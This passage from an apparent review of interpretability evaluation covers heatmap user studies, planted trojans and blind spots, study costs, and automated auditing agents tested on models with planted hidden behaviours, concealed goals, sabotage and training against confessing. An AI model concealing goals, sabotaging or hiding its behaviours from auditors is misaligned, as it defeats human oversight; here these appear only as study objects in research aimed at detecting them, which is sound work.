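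Each of the 200 participants saw line graphs that a supposed AI sorted into two classes. Every line was a random walk of 200 points, and the researchers had added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) 30 points wide. The random walk had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to pick out. A heatmap marked its location, but participants had to look at the line there to see whether it was a peak or a valley.

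The researchers lowered the correctness by sliding the highlighted region sideways, so that it overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant saw only one level. They practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without it. Guessing would be right half the time. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used:

| Correctness | Mean accuracy | Named the right pattern |
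|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% correctness than at 100%, but it did not fall meaningfully further at 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the data were consistent with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of 2. Baer and colleagues suggest that explanations stop helping below some threshold between 70% and 100% correctness.

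A steady decline would fit the results about as well. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points in the first step and 8.1 in the next, which left it close to chance, with little room to fall further.

Participants' results were also split in a way that the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 75% right. Lower correctness seems to have reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

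Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 named the right pattern. Nine named a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the line, and two named none. Some of these 11 may have learned to use the highlighted region without being able to describe what they were looking for. All 11 would count as misses in a rediscovery test with written answers but as successes in a prediction test, even though nine of them described the model wrongly.

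Naming the pattern is closer to the task in artefact rediscovery, and by that measure the slightly wrong heatmaps did no worse than the correct ones. The difference between 14 and 17 people could easily be chance. Only about a quarter of participants named the pattern even when the heatmaps always highlighted the right place, so a low rediscovery score would have been a poor reason to call the heatmaps incorrect.

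These results apply to artefacts only to a limited extent. Baer and colleagues simulated a classifier that always gave the right class for the right reason, so a correct explanation never looked like a mistake. In an artefact test, a correct heatmap highlights something that shouldn't matter, such as a watermark, so participants may think the heatmap is wrong. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the 70% heatmaps were merely useless or drew people's attention away from the right place.

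Earlier studies leave the same question open. According to Baer and colleagues, three earlier experiments varied correctness, but they compared correct explanations only with clearly wrong ones and measured how well people did a task with an AI's help. Other studies compared existing heatmap methods and found no clear link between computed correctness scores and human performance. The heatmaps also differed in appearance and complexity, which may have hidden any effect of correctness.

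### Did the model learn the artefact?

The formula assumes that the model relies on the artefact. If it doesn't, a participant who reports nothing is right, but the experimenter will record a miss.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained language models to have biases in medical reasoning, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, then tested them on cases with and without the relevant detail. Suppose a model gives the arthritis diagnosis for 80% of the women and 75% of the men. It has mostly learned to diagnose arthritis regardless of gender, so an explanation that doesn't mention gender may be nearly correct.

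Models can also have flaws that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove their starting model's existing quirks, so an investigator could report a real problem and get no credit for it.

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) avoided this by making the whole task artificial. They tested software designed to find blind spots, which are groups of similar images on which a classifier does much worse than usual. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained classifiers to detect whether a picture contained a square. To plant a blind spot, they mislabelled all the training pictures of a certain kind, such as those with both a square and a circle.

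The researchers then confirmed that the classifiers were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them. Since they knew every feature that could vary, they could treat any other reported blind spot as false. This isn't possible with ordinary photographs, because nobody can list all the ways they might be grouped.

### Could people have found it without the explanation?

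Some artefacts are easy to find by trying different inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers planted flaws in models that predict either death alone or a combined outcome of death or needing care. In eight models, they reversed the effect of one patient characteristic, such as age or drowsiness. The auditor, a language model, could only query the models and see their predictions. It found seven of the eight reversals in all three attempts.

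The auditor never found the eighth flaw, a reversed effect of visuospatial disorder. It had the smallest average effect, changing the predicted odds of death by a factor of about 1.8 for the patients it affected. Another flaw changed predictions for only 1% of patients, but it changed their odds by a factor of nearly 50, and the auditor found it every time.

If people could do as well without explanations, g would be 7/8, and a group that scored 90% with explanations would have a product of only 0.2. Testing a group without explanations would reveal the problem, but if that group finds nearly every artefact, the test can show little about what the explanations add.

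### How much can one artefact show?

An explanation method that reveals a watermark on trucks may still be wrong about how the model recognises cars, because finding the watermark confirms only one fact about one model. Planting several artefacts helps, but the number of artefacts limits the conclusion more than the number of participants does.

Suppose a tool reveals 6 of 12 triggers. If the 12 are a random sample of the triggers someone might plant, the tool's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%, however many people take the survey. Casper and colleagues chose easily recognised objects and textures for the 12 trojans in their survey, so these were not a random sample. They acknowledge that the small number of trojans could have affected their results.

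Computed tests can cover many more cases than user studies. Plumb and colleagues generated 100 combinations of dataset and classifier, each with one to three blind spots. They varied the number of blind spots independently of the features that defined them, to estimate how much each affected the result. A user study could use the same design by giving each participant a few of the many artefacts.

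### Are planted artefacts too easy?

Training on altered data tends to create a strong link between a trigger and an answer. Casper and colleagues therefore warn that finding trojans may be much easier than finding real faults.

TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting trojans, compared planted triggers with accidental weaknesses. Its researchers searched for small patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers, including clean ones with no planted trigger, misread a sign. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, such weaknesses existed in clean models but were milder than the planted triggers, which the programme had designed to work almost 100% of the time.

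Planted artefacts don't have to be that strong, however. The four secret triggers in the competition run by Casper and colleagues worked on between 18% and 40% of the pictures that contained them. The strongest, the potted plant, was not the easiest to find:

| Secret trigger | How often it worked | Entries that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 17.6% | 4 of 5 |
| Spoon | 24.2% | 5 of 5 |
| Carrot | 32.2% | 3 of 5 |
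| Potted plant | 40.0% | 3 of 5 |

Four triggers are too few to establish a trend, but the table shows that a trigger with a weak effect isn't necessarily hard to find.

Experimenters can also adjust the strength. Wang and colleagues mix the parameters of the altered model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q)·W(original) + q·W(altered)

The model has the full planted behaviour at q = 1 and none of it at q = 0. Testing people at several values of q would show how their ability to find the behaviour changes as it gets weaker.

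Wang and colleagues did this mainly to limit another kind of artificiality. Training a model to have one odd behaviour can damage its other abilities, which may make the behaviour harder to find. They applied the logit lens, which translates a model's internal activity into words, to 19 language models that other researchers had trained to have harmless quirks. The tool's success correlated at 0.76 with the models' scores on a general knowledge test. It revealed quirks better in models that more closely resembled the original.

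The training method can matter as much as the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in different ways and trained the models not to admit to them. Averaged over all the tools, the AI investigators succeeded 51% of the time with the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, and 22% with the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing.

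If a tool can't reveal a planted artefact, it is often sensible to presume that it won't reveal a subtler natural one either. This presumption depends on planting making the task easier, and the results with damaged models show that it doesn't always do so. Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear how strongly failure on their test counts against a tool.

### Do the results carry over to natural flaws?

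There is some evidence that methods that help people find planted artefacts also help reveal natural ones. In the film-review study, an automated test on a natural artefact ranked the three explanation methods in the same order as the students' results with planted words, though with so few methods the match could be chance. SNAFUE, one of the best tools for finding planted trojans, also found natural flaws in an image classifier, but the researchers didn't test whether the tools that did badly with trojans would have found fewer.

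Plumb and colleagues repeated their tests of blind-spot software on 100,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and report that the trends from the artificial pictures held. This suggests that simple pictures can be useful for comparing methods. But the researchers still controlled part of the set-up in the photograph experiments, and they tested the software without human participants. A method could group the right images equally well in both settings, but people might find the groups much harder to recognise in one of them.

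The organisers of the trojan competition call their test a "basic sanity check", because real faults may not resemble trojans. A trojan usually has one trigger that an experimenter can name, whereas the natural confusion SNAFUE found between two dog breeds had several possible causes. Even an accurate explanation of such a flaw might leave people unsure what to report, which would lower n without changing s.

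A direct test of transfer would rank the same explanation methods twice, by how often people find planted artefacts and by how often they find natural flaws that researchers have confirmed by editing the inputs. It would need more than three methods, because two unrelated rankings of three methods would match one time in six, compared with one time in 720 for six methods. Researchers would also need to have found some of the natural flaws without using any of the methods under test. Otherwise the comparison would favour whichever method had found them.

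## What do the tests cost, and can AI systems replace the participants?

More artefacts, features and control groups would make the results of both tests more convincing, but they cost money. Each intruder judgement is cheap, but a model may have thousands of features to test. A rediscovery study needs fewer answers, but each can take much longer, and researchers must first build and check the altered models.

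### The price of an answer

Baer and colleagues recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. They paid each person £3.00 for an estimated 20 minutes, or £9 an hour, so the study cost £600 before fees. Each person made 40 predictions, which works out at 7.5p per prediction. Half of the participants finished within 12 minutes and 18 seconds, including the instructions and a survey, so a prediction typically took less than 20 seconds.

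Picking the odd image out of five probably takes about as long as making one prediction in the study by Baer and colleagues, so 7.5p is a reasonable estimate for an intruder judgement on images. Five passages of text would take longer to read. Training adds little to the cost of an intruder test, because participants need only a few practice questions. In the study by Baer and colleagues, half of the 40 predictions were practice, so each one that counted towards the score cost 15p.

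Unusable answers make a study more expensive. Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 of their 240 participants, which raises the cost of each remaining participant by 25% if everyone is paid. Zimmermann and colleagues kept about 76,000 of more than 130,000 answers, so each usable answer cost 1.7 times as much on the same assumption. Baer and colleagues screened people beforehand, requiring a degree and a 98% approval rate on earlier work, and turned away anyone who failed a comprehension check twice. They didn't have to exclude any of the 200 people who finished.

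Casper and colleagues needed 1,000 different people for the trojan surveys, because anyone who took a second survey would have already seen the answer options. Each person answered questions on 12 triggers, plus an attention check with an obvious answer, and the researchers discarded responses from anyone who failed the check. The team doesn't report what it paid, but 12,000 answers at 7.5p each would cost £900. Both teams obtained ethics approval, which mainly takes staff time.

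Rediscovery costs more when participants have to find the artefact without a list of options. The students who looked for planted words in film reviews took 8 to 10 minutes per task. At £9 an hour, each attempt cost £1.20 to £1.50, the same as 16 to 20 intruder judgements. Professional auditors cost far more. The team in the sandbagging game spent 160 person-hours on five models, an average of 32 per model.

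Written answers also need raters. In the study by Baer and colleagues, two people independently coded all 200 descriptions of the pattern, disagreed on 27 and settled those by discussion.

Someone who has found an artefact can't search for it again, so each condition needs new people. If an explanation raises the hit rate from 50% to 70%, an experimenter needs about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If she tests a model with a planted artefact and a clean model, each with and without explanations, she needs 360 people, which costs £540 at £1.50 each. The same money would buy 7,200 intruder judgements, enough for ten on each of 720 features.

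### Building the models

An intruder test uses an existing model, so most of the work is collecting items for each feature and removing clues such as differences in length or highlighting.

For rediscovery, the experimenter also has to train and check the altered and clean models. Casper and colleagues limited the training by planting all 12 trojans in one network, which took two extra passes through the training data. They then made 100 pictures for each trigger with each method and kept the best ten as explanations.

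Language models need more preparation. AuditBench contains 56 models, four for each of its 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour using either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or 40,000 documents describing it. They checked each model's behaviour in 50 scenarios and used another 50 prompts to measure how often its answers disclosed that it had the behaviour.

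Using only one training method would be cheaper but could be misleading, because success varied so much between methods. *Would this change your answer?* makes the same point about auditing games in general, citing *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). But once a team has released its models, other researchers can test new tools on them without repeating the training.

### How many answers does a feature need?

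If the experimenter asks ten five-option questions about a feature, the probability of getting at least five right by guessing is

Σₖ₌₅¹⁰ C(10, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.033

The probability of at least four is 0.12, so a feature needs five correct answers to beat chance at the 5% level. If people's true accuracy on the feature is 50%, they reach five only 62% of the time. The table shows how this improves with more questions:

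| Questions per feature | Correct answers needed | Passes by guessing | Passes with true accuracy of 50% | Cost at 7.5p each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.7% | 19% | £0.38 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.3% | 62% | £0.75 |
| 17 | 7 | 3.8% | 83% | £1.28 |
| 30 | 11 | 2.6% | 95% | £2.25 |

Ten questions are enough for clearer features. If a feature's true accuracy is 65%, the human average on the SmolLM2 latents, it passes about 90% of the time.

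The errors add up when there are thousands of latents. Suppose an autoencoder has 10,000 latents, of which 2,000 have no theme and 8,000 have a true accuracy of 50%. Ten questions on each would cost £7,500. About 66 of the latents without a theme would pass by luck, and about 3,000 of the others would fail.

In that case, nearly all the latents that pass do have a theme. But if only 200 of the 10,000 had one, about 125 of those 200 would pass, along with about 320 latents that had no theme, so most of the "interpretable" latents would be false discoveries. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5%, the experimenter would have to require nine correct answers out of ten, and a latent with a true accuracy of 50% would pass that test about 1% of the time.

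Measuring only the autoencoder's average score costs much less. Asking one question about each of 400 randomly chosen latents would cost £30 and give a margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points.

All these figures assume that the answers are independent, and repeated answers from one person are not. Someone who works out a latent's theme on the second question will probably get the other eight right, while someone who doesn't know the vocabulary may guess every time. A common correction divides the number of answers by

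1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers from each person and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.3, ten answers from one person are worth about 2.7 independent ones.

Asking ten people the same question causes a similar problem, because all ten may find an intruder that stands out for an irrelevant reason. It is better to prepare ten questions for each latent and give each one to a different person. Each person can still answer one question on each of many latents, so the number of paid answers stays the same.

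Another way to save money is to test only promising latents. Jedryszek and Crook compared three autoencoders trained from different random starting points and selected latents with close matches in the other two. With this filter, they needed 1.9 evaluations per latent that passed the intruder test, compared with 8.3 without it. But the filter missed eight of the 17 latents that passed. It also discarded four of the five that responded to functional sites in proteins, which a biologist would probably find most interesting. Training the extra autoencoders would probably have cost more than the filter saved.

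### Language models as intruder judges

Lau and colleagues automated word intrusion in 2014. Their software measured how often the words in a question occurred together in a large collection of text and learned to pick the word that fitted worst. Its results matched people's well on which topic models were better, but less well on individual topics.

Later, researchers could give a language model almost the same instructions as a person. Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) did this in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, using topics that crowdworkers had already judged for Hoyle and colleagues. The language model's judgements correlated more strongly with people's than the older automated scores did.

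Language models can also answer many more questions. Paulo and Belrose, whose own scores agreed closely with Claude's, answered 10 to 20 questions about each latent and gave the language models 50 to 100. The extra questions make a model's score more precise, but only as a measure of what that model can do, somewhat as a hundred answers from one person would measure only that person's ability.

If the judge has a systematic bias, such as Claude's reliance on amino acids in the protein study, asking it more questions won't remove the bias. The wording of the instructions also somewhat affects the judge's accuracy. On latents known to track a single amino acid, accuracy ranged from 85% to 97% across four versions of the prompt.

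A sensible compromise is to have a language model judge all the latents and people judge a random sample, then use the people's answers to correct the model's average score. Suppose the model averages 55% on 10,000 latents. On a random sample of 200, people average 65% and the model averages 56%. People scored 9 points higher on the sample, so the estimated human average for all 10,000 is about 64%. This correction doesn't identify the individual latents that the model misjudged.

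### Automated auditors

Rediscovery is harder to automate, because the auditor may have to decide what to look for. Casper and colleagues tried automating only the last step, saying what a set of pictures has in common. One program captioned pictures that SNAFUE had found, and ChatGPT summarised the captions. This worked for cats and children. For black and white objects, the method identified the objects but missed some of their shared qualities, and ChatGPT found no common theme in a set of pictures with stripes or bars. People were clearly better, although these were 2023 models.

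Newer systems run the whole investigation. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (a July 2025 post) describes an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. This agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Another agent from the project looked for the concealed goal in the model from Marks and colleagues. It found the goal in 13% of single runs, and in 42% when the researchers combined the findings of several agents. Three of four human teams had found it.

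AuditBench allows a much larger comparison because its investigator is a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The investigator chats with the target and may also have an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model counts the run as a success if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each of the 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 times in total. People would need almost 6,000 hours to do the same, even at half an hour per run, and nobody could audit the same model twice without remembering the answer.

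These are some of the success rates:

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated test conversations | 30.9% |
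| Answers from a model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a helper model writes 20 or 100 different prompts at once. When the investigator wrote its own prompts for the same techniques, success was 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than with chat alone. Most of the benefit therefore came from the helper, which tried many more inputs than the investigator would have by itself.

The rates are hard to interpret as absolute measures of skill, because ten guesses at common faults such as flattery might include the right answer by luck. Running the investigator on the original model and comparing its guesses with the 14 behaviours would provide a baseline.

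### When the tool helps and the auditor doesn't benefit

To study the tool-to-agent gap, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. A language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each piece of a tool's output was strong evidence for that behaviour. This is similar to measuring s in the earlier formula.

When investigators could supply the first words of the model's answer, they often wasted this useful tool by choosing words the model would probably have used anyway. They also misread clear evidence. When one model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, investigators took this for flattery, even though the summaries described the growing enthusiasm directly.

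A tool can also distract investigators. Those who read the summaries of test conversations asked the model about a third as many questions as those with chat alone. They found one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone, but they found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the investigators followed these false leads.

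Tools that examine or change the model's internal activity helped with only some models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

Giving an automated system more freedom doesn't reliably help either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared a one-step system with an agent that worked in several rounds and used an average of 14.2 tool calls to analyse each component of a network. The two did about equally well, and neither consistently matched analyses by people.

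#### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* tested tools on unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, the language model Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a short program and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. The program called its two inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers' system renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had evidently caused it.

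The system, CHIVE, finds such behaviours automatically. A language model reads 30 responses to each prompt and flags anything unexpected. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper agent.

The researchers tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two described the activity in words. They asked another AI system to predict whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. This predictor always saw the conversation and sometimes also had one of the tools. None of the tools improved the predictions, and this held for predictors from three companies.

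The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. Output from the tool that produced free-form descriptions included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The predictor had to infer the cause from hints, which were sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading.

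The researchers contrast this with how the same kinds of tools succeeded on planted behaviours. The comparison is inexact because predicting the effect of a given edit is a different task from naming a hidden behaviour. The predictor could also read the whole conversation, which may have left little for the tools to add. Still, the result supports the paper's warning about relying on planted behaviours.

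### What is lost without people

An intruder test judged by a language model doesn't directly measure whether people can see a theme. The model may use the meaning of "basidia", which most readers don't know, or a punctuation pattern that nobody would look for. It may also fail to detect a theme that is obvious to a specialist.

In rediscovery, replacing the participants changes n, how often someone notices an artefact that the explanation shows. An agent can read every feature in a long list without getting tired, so it may handle a cluttered display better than a person would. People may be better at recognising which piece of evidence matters. In the sabotage audit by Treutlein and colleagues, the researcher caught two saboteurs that the automated agent's report had missed. An agent's success rate doesn't measure how useful human engineers would find the explanation.

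Agents are still better for some purposes. They make it practical to compare many versions of a tool before testing the best few on people. They are also the right participants if agents will do the audits.

However, recruiting people doesn't guarantee human answers. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had 44 Mechanical Turk workers summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. In a later study, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the share at around 30%. Asking workers not to use language models and making the models harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, reduced that share by about half.

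Those estimates are for writing tasks, and language models have improved a great deal since. Intruder tests with pictures are probably less affected, because a worker can pick an odd image in less time than it takes to consult a chatbot. Workers are more tempted to use a chatbot for long passages and written descriptions of an artefact. Attention checks offer little protection, because a language model can usually pass them.

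This is a particular problem for studies that compare human and machine judges. If some of the "human" answers come from a language model, the human and machine scores will match more closely than they should, and the machine will look like a better substitute for people than it is. Researchers can reduce the risk by testing a smaller group in person and checking whether their scores match those from the online participants.
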